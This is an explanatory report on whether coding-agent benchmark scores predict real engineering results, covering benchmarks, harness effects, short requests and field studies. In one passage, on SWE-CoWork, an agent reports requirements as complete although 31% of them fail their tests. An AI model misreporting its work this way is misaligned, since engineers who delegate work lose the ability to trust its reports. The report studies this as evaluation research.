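Tests are an especially poor guide for refactoring because they mostly check that the code still behaves as before, not that its structure has improved. In SWE Atlas, Raghavendra and colleagues had an AI judge check each refactoring against a list of about 17 criteria. On the tests alone, every model would have passed 60–80% of the tasks, but the share that met the required criteria was about 15 to 40 points lower. Siegel (2026) reports in *SWE Atlas is Complete* that typical faults were old code the agent had replaced but not removed and places in the codebase it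 had not updated. For the example engineer, who spends 40% of her time on refactoring, a pass rate based on tests would be badly misleading.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) is the most useful source for comparing the two kinds of result because it reports both for the same patches. Its 100 tasks come from 12 open-source projects, and the instructions are short, like a message from a colleague. A patch is a "basic" solve if it behaves correctly. To be a "tasteful" solve, it must also satisfy a task-specific rubric, avoid bloat, follow the project's practices and compare well enough with an expert's solution. Two AI models judge the last two criteria. The bar is low, since a patch only needs to score above 2 out of 5 on each. Henry Ehrenberg, who leads the benchmark, compares this to getting better than a D at school.

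Opus 5.5 leads Snorkel AI's table from late November 2026, with 61.8% basic solves and 39.3% tasteful solves. The average difference between the two rates across all 23 models is 21 points. The gap METR found in older models therefore persists in the newest ones, at least according to AI judges.

The table also suggests that models are improving at more than passing tests. Among patches that behaved correctly, the share that also passed the quality checks rose from 39% for Opus 4.7 to 64% for Opus 5.5. OpenAI's models improved similarly, from 41% for GPT-5.4 to 61% for GPT-6 Astra.

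*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 242 tasks built from developers' recorded sessions with coding agents. An AI judge scores each patch for clarity, design and fit with the repository, and a zero means a defect that should block a merge. The researchers first ran the judge on the developer's original change for each task and dropped the task if that change failed. This deals with overly harsh grading before testing, whereas METR corrected for it afterwards. The best of 12 combinations of model and harness solved 39.3% of the tasks.

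Acceptance is an imperfect measure of success. Maintainers merged 71% of the 33,596 agent pull requests from everyday work in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), but some merged changes don't do what they were meant to do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches in which coding agents had tried to make software faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower.

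### What this means for the three predictions

A score based on tests is probably higher than an engineer's own success rate. In the earlier example, an 80% score that applied fully to her bug fixes added 24 points to her overall rate. If only 64% of the fixes that passed tests were good enough to merge, as with Opus 5.5 on Senior SWE-Bench, her success rate on bug fixes would be 51%, and they would add about 15 points. If she is willing to ask for revisions, her success rate on bug fixes might be somewhere between 51% and 80%.

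The stricter standard of maintainer acceptance matters less for ranking two tools, but it can change the order if one of them writes cleaner code. In METR's study, Opus 4, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 produced similar numbers of patches that passed the tests (60, 61 and 63). METR also estimated how long a task each model could complete half the time. Sonnet 4.5 ranked first of the five models under both standards, with 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. GPT-5 fell from second, with 39 minutes, to joint last, with 2. These estimates are unstable because few of the tasks are very short or very long, but GPT-5's fall fits the maintainers' complaints about its code quality.

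Senior SWE-Bench allows a broader check. Its 23 models form 253 pairs, and in four of those the two models have the same basic solve rate. The remaining pairs show how often the model with more basic solves has fewer tasteful ones:

| Difference in basic solve rate | Pairs of models | Pairs whose order reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 points | 58 | 18 (31%) |
| 5 to less than 15 points | 108 | 16 (15%) |
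| 15 points or more | 83 | 0 |

The basic and tasteful scores agree partly because a tasteful solve must also be a basic one, and some of the reversals between close tools are probably luck. But when tools are far apart on the same tasks, grading for quality rarely seems to change which one scores higher. For close tools, an engineer who cares about quality should look for a score that includes it. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, scores 12 points higher than Opus 4.8 on basic solves but 3 points lower on tasteful ones.

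A model's large lead on one benchmark may also be much smaller on another. Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 by 21.4 points on SWE-bench Pro, but on Senior SWE-Bench it leads by only 1.1 points on basic solves and 5.2 on tasteful ones. The quality checks can't explain most of that drop, because the lead is already small when only correctness is counted. The two benchmarks also differ in tasks, instructions and harnesses.

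## How an engineer's requests, codebase and tools differ from the benchmark's

An engineer's own work can differ from SWE-bench Pro and Senior SWE-Bench as much as the two benchmarks differ from each other. Her requests are usually shorter than GitHub bug reports. She does kinds of work that most benchmarks leave out, in a codebase that no benchmark includes, and runs the model with her own tools and settings. Researchers measured several of these differences in 2025 and 2026, and some matter much more than others.

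### Short requests with missing information

People who report a bug on GitHub are writing to strangers, so they tend to describe what went wrong, what should happen instead and how to reproduce the problem. An engineer working with an agent in her own project might write only "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command". This example comes from *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026), which studies how much benchmark tasks differ from engineers' actual requests.

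Kim and colleagues took requests from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers worked with agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. They started with 1,589 opening messages that asked for new code or help with a bug. They discarded more than half because a program or a language model had written them, which left 718 typed by people. They then had GPT-5.4 label the information in these requests and in 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

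In 88% of the real requests, people described the problem and added at most minor details, such as a link or a date. The same was true of 7% of the benchmark tasks.

| Information | Real requests that include it | Benchmark tasks that include it | Average effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% | 8.0 points lower |
| Bug fix: steps to reproduce | 8.9% | 66.9% | No clear effect |
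| Bug fix: environment (versions, operating system) | 3.3% | 25.9% | No clear effect |
| Feature request: reason for wanting it | 8.9% | 96.1% | 3.4 points lower |

To measure the effect on success, the researchers turned 381 of the benchmark tasks into realistic requests. GPT-5.4 sorted the sentences of each description by the kind of information in them. The researchers kept only the kinds that real users typically give, and GPT-5.4 reworded what remained in a casual style. The code, the hidden tests and the reference solution stayed the same. Seven models attempted both versions three times in the same simple harness. All seven did worse on the realistic version, by 4.0 to 8.0 points, with an average drop of 6.4. Success fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and by 3.7 on feature requests.

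Scores fall more on bug fixes because a description of a fault often doesn't specify what the program should do instead. If an engineer reports only that a program crashes on empty input, the agent has to guess whether the program should return an empty result or show an error message. Kim and colleagues tested this with four of the models by removing one kind of information at a time. Leaving out the desired behaviour lowered scores by 8.0 points, while leaving out the steps to reproduce, the environment and all other details lowered them by only 1.8 points altogether. Leaving out the reason for wanting a feature lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but one model accounted for about half of that drop. Casual wording had no consistent effect.

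An engineer may therefore gain more from adding a sentence that states the desired behaviour than from changing models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest of the four models, fixed 48.1% of the bugs when given only a description of the problem, while each of the three weaker models fixed more than 52% when also given the desired behaviour.

The 6.4-point drop is only a rough guide to what an engineer would lose. The 381 tasks all included every kind of information, so the researchers could remove more from them than from a typical benchmark task. For example, about a quarter of the benchmarks' bug reports don't state the desired behaviour. The tests also stayed just as strict, so a model that interpreted a short request in a reasonable but different way failed the task. An engineer might have accepted the result or corrected it in her next message.

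Kim and colleagues also did not test the strongest models of 2026. The seven models they tested fixed about 17% fewer bugs when given short descriptions instead of full ones. With the same proportional drop, a tool that fixes 80% of bugs from full descriptions would fix about 66% from short ones. A stronger model's drop may be smaller, since it may be better at guessing what the engineer wants.

The order of the models barely changed. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, past Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the other six stayed in the same order. MiMo's original score was within about a point of both models it passed. MiMo leads Qwen by only half a point on the realistic requests, but Qwen costs about 2.5 times as much per task. An engineer who chose Qwen for its slightly higher score on the original tasks would pay more without getting better results.

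An earlier study, *Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2025), found a much larger effect on public benchmarks. It analysed how developers used a popular chat-based coding agent, then rewrote benchmark tasks to resemble their requests. The tasks came from two public benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and a TypeScript one, and a private C# benchmark. The study concluded that the public benchmarks overestimated some models' abilities by more than 50%, and the private one by about 10% to 16%. The comparable average for RealSWE is about 15%.

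The figure of more than 50% applies only to some models. Kim and colleagues also point out that the earlier team changed several properties of each task at once, so it is hard to tell which change lowered the scores. Memorization might explain the difference between the public and private results, since a model may not reproduce a fix it has seen once the issue is reworded. But when Chen and colleagues reworded public issues and kept the information, scores fell by at most 2 points.

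### A wider mix of work

Even with realistic wording, these benchmarks consist almost entirely of bug fixes and new features. Kim and colleagues found only two exceptions, both refactorings, among the 1,231 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-bench Pro. Refactoring and questions about code make up 70% of the example engineer's work.

Slinko, Golubev and Titov, who work at the code-editor company JetBrains, analysed 4,782 sessions in which its customers used a coding agent for everyday work (*Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, 2026). A language model sorted the roughly 14,000 messages into 16 types. Bug fixes (25.9%) and new features (18.9%) were the most common, but together they made up less than half, compared with 93.8% of SWE-bench Pro. In sessions with at least three messages, 9.7% of messages were general programming questions and 6.1%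 were about how the project's own code worked. People also had the agent plan changes, review code, refactor and run commands.

They often switched between these types within a session. Someone might start with a feature request, ask how existing code behaves, discuss a plan and then ask for a review. Still, 50.9% of the sessions contained only one message, so a typical benchmark's single-request format is realistic for about half of them.

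The percentages are approximate. On a sample of 100 sessions, three models agreed on 76.1% of the labels on average, and the researchers had no human labels to check them against. Slinko and colleagues also classify 54.7% of SWE-bench Pro as new features and 39.1% as bug fixes, while Kim and colleagues put the shares at 43.2% and 56.5%. Both teams found little else in the benchmark.

The mix also depends on whose sessions the researchers collect. Slinko and colleagues took 1,000 sessions from each of three public collections and sorted the messages in the same way. SpecStory, which comes from users of code editors, was closest to the JetBrains data but had more planning. In DataClaw, which volunteers contribute to, people mostly gave short instructions to run something. Requests to plan or to run commands dominated SWE-chat. No single mix is realistic for everyone, so the researchers want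 benchmark makers to name the users they have in mind and measure what those users do. RealSWE's requests imitate those of SWE-chat users, so they may not match what other users ask for.

Slinko and colleagues propose a score for how closely a benchmark matches a group of users. It compares the number of messages per session, the types of request, and how often each type follows another. For each of these they calculate a similarity *S*, which is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference between two distributions that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The overall score is

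100 × (*S*<sub>length</sub> × *S*<sub>type</sub> × *S*<sub>order</sub>)<sup>1/3</sup>.

A complete mismatch in any of the three makes the product zero. SWE-bench Pro scores zero against the longer JetBrains sessions because each of its tasks is a single message. The researchers raised the score to 59.6 by splitting each task into three messages, and to 77.8 by adding questions about the code. They had compared similar versions with SWE-chat in an earlier test on 64 tasks, where the best one scored 45.6.

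They also used the split tasks to test whether agents do worse when people give them the work gradually. Four models attempted 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks, both with the full description at the start and in three steps that together contained the same requirements. Working in steps roughly doubled the cost, but the success rate rose for some models and fell for others, mostly by no more than it varied between repeated runs. The researchers ran no significance tests, so they could have missed a small effect. But the result gives no reason to expect agents to succeed much less often when they work in steps, as long as they eventually get all the information.

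### Requirements that emerge later

In real sessions, engineers often add requirements in later messages. Lu and colleagues, who built a benchmark from developers' recorded sessions, had a model describe 34 tasks that had each taken several sessions. Descriptions written from the first message alone covered 26% of the requirements, those written from the whole first session covered 54%, and those written from all the sessions covered 75%. Someone who writes a benchmark task after the work is finished can look up the later requirements, but an engineer may not know them when she types her first message.

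In a company, other people may hold the missing information. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests agents on 101 development jobs in 101 real repositories, set in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a short handover note. It has to find the requirements by reading documents and asking the right people, resolve any contradictions and write the code, which private tests check. According to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), a German article about the benchmark, an average reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines of code in 60 files, and about six colleagues hold the requirements.

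The best two of the 11 models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the jobs. KIberblick reports that GPT-6 Astra completed eight jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 seven, and no other model more than one. The completion rate is low partly because one failed test fails the whole job. If a job had six independent requirements and an agent met each one 63% of the time, it would meet all six 6% of the time (0.63<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.06).

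Scattered information explains only part of the failure. When GPT-6 Astra got all the requirements at the start, its test pass rate rose by about 16 percentage points, but it did not complete any more jobs. Opus 5.5 lost track of requirements at several stages. It sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague, yet obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. KIberblick reports that the model never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. Of the requirements the model reported as complete, 31% failed their tests. An engineer who delegates a large job would have to check such a report herself.

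A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the colleagues, and real people might behave differently, for instance by reminding the agent of something it had forgotten. Newer models may also be much better at this kind of coordination. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests 18 models on 56 simulated days of office work, where colleagues have to do parts of a shared project. Claude Fable 5.2 completed every duty without a prohibited action on 69.6% of the days, while 13 of the models did so on fewer than 20%. The work isn't programming, but the results suggest that models differ a lot in how well they coordinate, which a benchmark with one complete description per task cannot measure.

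### One private codebase

An engineer's codebase is harder to study because companies rarely publish their code. Most benchmarks use popular open-source projects, and Chen and colleagues found that familiarity with such projects raised models' scores by several points. In Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026), the developer advocate Waldek Mastykarz writes that an agent working in a company may instead find internal libraries it has never seen, a team's own conventions, and instruction files that override much of its default behaviour. He argues that a model that is excellent with Django might be mediocre with an internal framework that looks similar but works differently.

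This is plausible, but Mastykarz offers no data. Mastykarz also goes too far in claiming that a score carries no information about work the benchmark did not test. If that were true, the article's recommendation to use scores to rule out weak models would make no sense.

Benchmarks also cover fewer codebases than their hundreds of tasks might suggest. Kim and colleagues calculate an effective number of repositories,

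*N* = 1 / Σ*p*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>2</sup>,

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of tasks from repository *i*. If all repositories supply equally many tasks, *N* is simply the number of repositories, and it falls when a few of them dominate. The 848 benchmark tasks that Kim and colleagues left out of RealSWE come from 23 repositories, but their effective number is only 11.0, partly because Django supplied 22.5% of them. For the 381 tasks they used, it is 13.9.

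An average over a dozen or so projects can be far off for a particular project. In METR's study, the gap between the rate of passing the tests and the rate of satisfying the maintainers ranged from 18 to 43 percentage points across only three projects.

If a company keeps its server and its mobile app in separate repositories, a new feature may need changes to both. *CrossSWE* (2026) is a benchmark of such tasks, drawn from changes on GitHub between January 2025 and September 2026 that substantially edited at least two repositories. The information about each change was usually scattered over several discussions and notes, so *CrossSWE* rewrites it as one self-contained description. Spanning several repositories makes the codebases more realistic than in most benchmarks, but the rewritten requests are no more realistic.

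### The same model in nine harnesses

Even on identical tasks, a model's score can vary widely with the software around it. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list nine leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench:

| Harness | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| ForgeCode | 79.8% |
| Capy | 75.3% |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% |
| TongAgents | 71.9% |
| Droid | 69.9% |
| Crux | 66.9% |
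| Mux | 66.5% |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9% |
| Claude Code | 58.0% |

The gap between the top and bottom entries is 21.8 points, about the same as Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro. The two entries' margins of error are 1.6 and 2.9 points, so luck can't explain the gap. Claude Code came last, even though Anthropic makes both it and Opus 4.6.

A harness can affect the result at every step of a task. If the harness makes the model run the project's tests after each edit, for example, the model may correct a mistake it would otherwise have left in the final patch.

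An engineer shouldn't expect to gain 22 points by switching to ForgeCode, because the different teams that built these harnesses may have used different settings, and some may have adapted theirs to Terminal-Bench in ways that don't help elsewhere. Gorinova and colleagues cite smaller differences on SWE-bench Verified, where custom harnesses changed Claude Opus 4.5's score by 4 to 10 points compared with a standard one.

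Comparing all models in one standard harness removes some differences, but the harness may suit one model better than another. AI companies may train a model with particular tools, for example, so it may work less well with others. Gorinova and colleagues also cite research in which the effectiveness of the same harness, for a given amount of text, varied three- to sevenfold depending on the model. Nobody can therefore work out the score of a model and harness together from their separate averages. This is why Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and agent.

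The standard harness may also differ greatly from the engineer's. Kim et al. and Slinko et al. both used mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. An engineer's harness might add documentation search, instruction files and a dozen other tools. Mastykarz suggests that some models do well in a simple harness but choose badly among many tools, while others benefit from the extra context.

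### Settings and computers

The engineer also chooses settings, such as how much computation the model spends on each answer. More computation does not always help. Fable 5.2, for example, scored lower at maximum effort.

The computer that runs the agent also affects its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the fewest computing resources. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

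ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's experiments with six setups. Up to about three times the resources specified for a task, the extra capacity mainly prevented failures unrelated to the agent's ability, such as a program crashing because it ran out of memory. Beyond that point, agents began to solve tasks they couldn't solve before. An agent with more memory may be able to use an approach that would crash on a smaller machine.

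Benchmark makers can reduce this problem. Terminal-Bench's makers used Anthropic's method to set new limits on time, processing power and memory for version 4.0, and they report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. The new limits make published scores more comparable with each other but don't make the test machine more like the engineer's.

Scores also vary between runs with the same setup. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two harnesses. They found that a single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. A published lead of two or three points could therefore come from the harness, the settings, the computer or luck, even if the two models are equally good.

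Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require every entry to state its exact model, harness version, environment and dataset version. They also want each team to submit at least one extra result with something other than the model changed. An engineer could then see how much of a tool's lead might disappear in her own setup.

### Two engineers with opposite rankings

Because of these differences, two engineers can compare the same tools carefully and reach opposite conclusions. In RealSWE, when the 189 feature requests included a reason for the feature, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 44.1% of them and MiMo V2.5 Pro 42.2%. Without the reason, the rates fell to 37.0% and 40.2%. The gaps between the models are small and partly luck, but if they are real, an engineer who explains why she wants a feature would be right to prefer DeepSeek for her work, and a colleague who never does would be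 right to prefer MiMo for his.

A company choosing one tool for a thousand engineers can mostly ignore such differences. If one tool is better on average, the engineers it suits gain more in total than the others lose. A single engineer needs to know whether she is one of the others, and she can't learn that from an average, even one from a benchmark that represents the whole profession perfectly.

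The chance that she is an exception depends on the size of the average lead and on how much engineers differ. Suppose tool A's success rate is 2 points higher than tool B's on average, and the difference varies between engineers in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. Tool B is then better for about 34% of engineers. If A's average lead is 10 points, B is better for only about 2%. The 5-point standard deviation is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. If it were 10 points, B would be better for about 16% of engineers even with A's 10-point lead.

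## How well benchmark scores predict results at work

All the differences described so far could weaken the link between a benchmark score and an engineer's results. To measure how much of the link remains, someone has to test several models with known scores in people's everyday work and check whether the higher-scoring models get better results. The people and the tasks should stay the same for every model, because otherwise the comparison may pick up differences between users instead of models.

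Such tests are still rare. Companies that sell coding tools can see which models their customers use and which code changes those customers keep, but publish little of this data. The most thorough public test so far was possible only because a government order cut off users' access to a leading model.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used the interruption to compare the two models as used by the same people.

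Pull requests made with Claude Code sometimes name the model. Hua used this to find 297 developers on GitHub who had worked with Fable 5 in its first three days, and calculated the share of their pull requests that were merged within a week. The control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. If the Fable 5 users' merge rate fell during the suspension and the control group's did not, the loss of the model would be the likely cause.

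The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 than without it. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from −1.4 to +4.3 points, so the true effect could be zero. Hua also looked at ordinary upgrades, comparing the same developers' pull requests in the week before a new model came out and the week after:

| Change of model | Gain on SWE-bench Pro (points) | Change in merge rate (points, with 95% interval) |
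|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | 10.9 | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | 4.9 | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 | 5.1 | +1.8 (−0.6 to +4.3) |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 10.0 | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | 10.7 | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5 | 18.1 | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |

Hua pooled five of the six upgrades, leaving out the first Sonnet upgrade because it had too few developers of one kind. The average change was −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2. Developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who did not, but this could also be chance, since the interval ran from −4.9% to +10.2%. Their code failed automatic checks about as often as before.

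### Why merges may hide a difference

Hua correctly concludes that the benchmark gains did not show up in the work developers kept, but merges are a blunt measure of how good a model is. Before the upgrades, developers were already merging about 95% of their pull requests within a week. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% of those merged were merged by the developer who opened them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge in these data therefore mostly means that a developer was satisfied with their own change. Benchmarks count every failed attempt, but these data leave out attempts so bad that the developer threw them away without opening a pull request.

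The suspension data are especially hard to interpret. About 8% of the Fable 5 users' pull requests went unmerged while the model was unavailable, so even a perfect model could have raised the merge rate by only 8 points. The developers also used Fable 5 for only some of their work when they had it. Hua estimates that using it raised the chance of a merge by 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0, so Fable 5 might have prevented nearly all the failures to merge or none of them.

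The upgrade data are more precise. Even after Hua subtracted the change among developers who had not switched, the upper end of the interval for the average gain was only +0.9 points. Merges within one hour did not become more common either, although they started at about 77% and had plenty of room to rise. So the new models probably did little to increase the share of finished changes that developers kept.

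There are at least three possible reasons. First, Hua's explanation is that people mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, which Hua cites, more than half could fully hand over at most 20% of their work. The benchmark could then rank the models correctly, but the stronger model's extra ability would go unused. Second, some of the benchmark gains may not be real. Opus 5.5 scored 89.9%, well above what a model could get by solving only the tasks that OpenAI judged sound in its audit. Third, a better model may save its user some prompting and correcting before the pull request exists, which Hua did not measure.

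For one engineer, it also matters that Hua's main estimate gives every pull request equal weight, so the heaviest users dominate it. When Hua included all of the developers' pull requests and gave each developer equal weight, access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 7.1. This was the only version of the suspension analysis with a statistically significant effect, and with so many versions, one such result may be luck.

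Two earlier studies that Hua cites did find benefits from better models. In one, contributions to open-source Python packages rose after GitHub upgraded the model behind its Copilot assistant in June 2022. In the other, an experiment on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, each year of model progress cut the time needed by about 8%. But the first study compared projects rather than the same developers, and the second used tasks that the researchers had set.

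### Benchmarks made from companies' own sessions

Some companies have built benchmarks from their own engineers' work. These resemble an engineer's workload much more closely than SWE-bench Pro does, and they can show whether models rank in the same order on private code.

*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such benchmark at Meta, called Harvest. The researchers began with tens of thousands of code changes linked to conversations with an internal coding assistant. They kept conversations in which a developer typed a single request that led to one approved and merged change. A language model removed requests that tests could not check, such as questions about code, and the researchers dropped any that mentioned the solution.

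Meta keeps its code in one huge repository, and the search indexes and build tools for older versions expire, so the researchers could not go back to the code as it had been. Instead, they reversed each change in the current code. A language model then picked out existing tests that depended on the changed code. The researchers ran these tests three times without the change and kept those that failed the third time, since the first two runs often fail for unrelated technical reasons. This left 132 tasks. Almost half of them are in Hack, a programming language that Meta developed, and only 18.9% are in Python, according to the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well do public benchmarks predict AI coding agent performance in production?*

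Five models attempted every task three times. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 58.2%, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about a point less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored below these three, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was lowest at 42.9%. Jha and colleagues treat the top three as tied because their scores varied more between runs than they differed from each other. Loading files of instructions about Meta's codebase raised the score by 6.4 points in a simple harness, far more than the gap between the top three, but did not help in a harness with better tools.

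Jha and colleagues do not compare this ranking with a public one. The broad order is unsurprising because Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap model, so we learn little from it about whether public scores would have helped Meta choose. The newsletter's question remains open. Harvest also grades by tests, like most public benchmarks, and its tasks are probably easier than Meta's usual work, because each comes from a conversation in which a developer kept some of the AI's code. Requests for which the assistant produced nothing worth keeping are therefore missing.

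At ByteDance, Lu and colleagues made 56 tasks from engineers' sessions in one of the company's TypeScript repositories, using the method behind their 242 public tasks. They ran one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, on both sets in three harnesses:

| Harness | Public tasks solved | ByteDance tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 26.4% | 20.8% |
| Pi | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| OpenCode | 25.2% | 15.5% |

The harnesses rank in the same order on the company's tasks as on public projects, but the gap between first and last grows from 1.2 to 5.3 points because of code quality. OpenCode's patches passed the company's tests as often as Codex's, but the AI judge rejected more of them. With 56 tasks, a gap of 5.3 points is only three tasks, which is too little evidence for choosing a harness. Still, the result shows how a small difference on public projects could become a larger one in a codebase with strict conventions.

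The code-editor company Cursor has a similar benchmark, CursorBench, made from real sessions in its product. Epoch AI notes that its tasks include planning, code review and understanding a codebase as well as editing. One task consists of an error report and the single word "fix", according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article about Cursor's use of Fable 5. Cursor's head-to-head results for its own models, in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), allow a comparison with a public benchmark:

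| Model | SWE-bench Multilingual | CursorBench |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 56.9% | 38.0% |
| Composer 1.5 | 65.9% | 44.2% |
| Composer 2 | 73.7% | 61.3% |

The three models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, as one would expect of successive versions, but the sizes of the improvements differ. Composer 1.5 gained more over the previous version than Composer 2 did on the public benchmark (9.0 points against 7.8), but far less on Cursor's tasks (6.2 against 17.1).

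### Comparisons with what users do

According to the same promotional article, Cursor built CursorBench because public scores no longer matched how developers received new models. In March 2026, Cursor published a chart comparing CursorBench scores with results from its users. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) calls this chart the most important evidence for Cursor's claim that its benchmark better matches users' experience, but notes that outsiders cannot verify it.

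GitHub found a weaker relationship between scores on its own tests and what users accepted. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that suggests edits while a developer types. The team ran twenty A/B experiments, which give different groups of users different versions of the product. For ten of them, it also had scores on 19 test cases that it considered essential. The correlations between these scores and the main measures of what users accepted were only 0.06 to 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. With ten experiments, a correlation would have to be above about 0.6 to stand out from chance, so the team could have missed a moderate relationship. It still uses the 19 cases to catch known faults, but does not claim that they predict how users will respond.

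Results were more encouraging for code-review tools. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) ranks them both by how well their comments match experts' comments on 50 pull requests and by how developers responded to their comments on more than 500,000 pull requests. The two rankings agreed fairly well on precision, roughly the share of a tool's comments that are worth making (rank correlation 0.69). They did not agree on a combined measure that also counts the problems a tool misses (−0.05). An offline test can therefore predict which tool's comments developers will find useful, but this depends heavily on the measure used. The same may not be true of agents that write code.

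### Acceptance rates in live repositories

Gorinova and colleagues contrast scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified with the share of agents' pull requests that real projects accept. They cite research by Li and colleagues on 456,000 agent pull requests in 61,000 repositories, where acceptance rates were between 35% and 64%. Benchmark scores and acceptance rates measure different things, so this contrast doesn't prove that benchmarks exaggerate.

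A benchmark gives every tool the same tasks and counts every result, but in a live repository people decide which tasks to give an agent and which results to submit. If an agent does 60 out of 100 tasks well, an engineer who opens a pull request for every result will have 60% accepted. With the same agent, a colleague who spots and discards 30 of the 40 failures will submit 70 pull requests and have 60 accepted, or 86%.

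Acceptance rates also depend on who decides. Li and colleagues' figures are far below the roughly 95% in Hua's study, where most developers merged their own work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that most pull requests by a person working with an AI were closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that review was much more common in the open-source repositories of 224 organisations working on AI. Another person reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

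Rankings based on acceptance can be wrong for the same reasons. On seven Wednesdays in July and August 2026, developers merged 91.7% of the pull requests that named Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those that named Fable 5. When Hua compared pull requests by the same developer in the same repository, Opus 4.8's lead shrank from 2.6 points to 0.9, a difference that could be chance. Most of the original lead seems to have come from which developers used each model and in which repositories.

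### Time saved and software released

An engineer can't work out how much time a tool saves from its success rate alone, even if that rate is exact. Suppose a task takes her an hour by hand, and an agent succeeds 80% of the time. If writing the request and checking the result take 15 minutes, and she does the failed tasks herself, she spends an average of 27 minutes per task (15 + 0.2 × 60). If the code is hard to check, and writing the request and checking the result take 50 minutes, her average is 62 minutes, slightly longer than doing the work by hand.

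Something like the second case may have happened in METR's 2025 trial. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). The tools dated from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about today's tools.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both intervals included zero. METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because AI had become too popular for the design to work:

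- Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their tasks without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put people off.
- Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.
- One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.
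- People who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

The first two problems excluded the people and tasks most likely to benefit, so METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. The shift from a slowdown to a likely speedup is consistent with better-scoring models being more useful. But METR calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change, and neither trial compared different models.

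More code does not necessarily mean more finished software either. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, follows a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. AI came to write about 90% of the pull requests. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and AI reviews made up for some of the drop. In such a company, a better coding model may just lengthen the review queue and have little effect on how much software the company releases.

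### Which predictions have been tested

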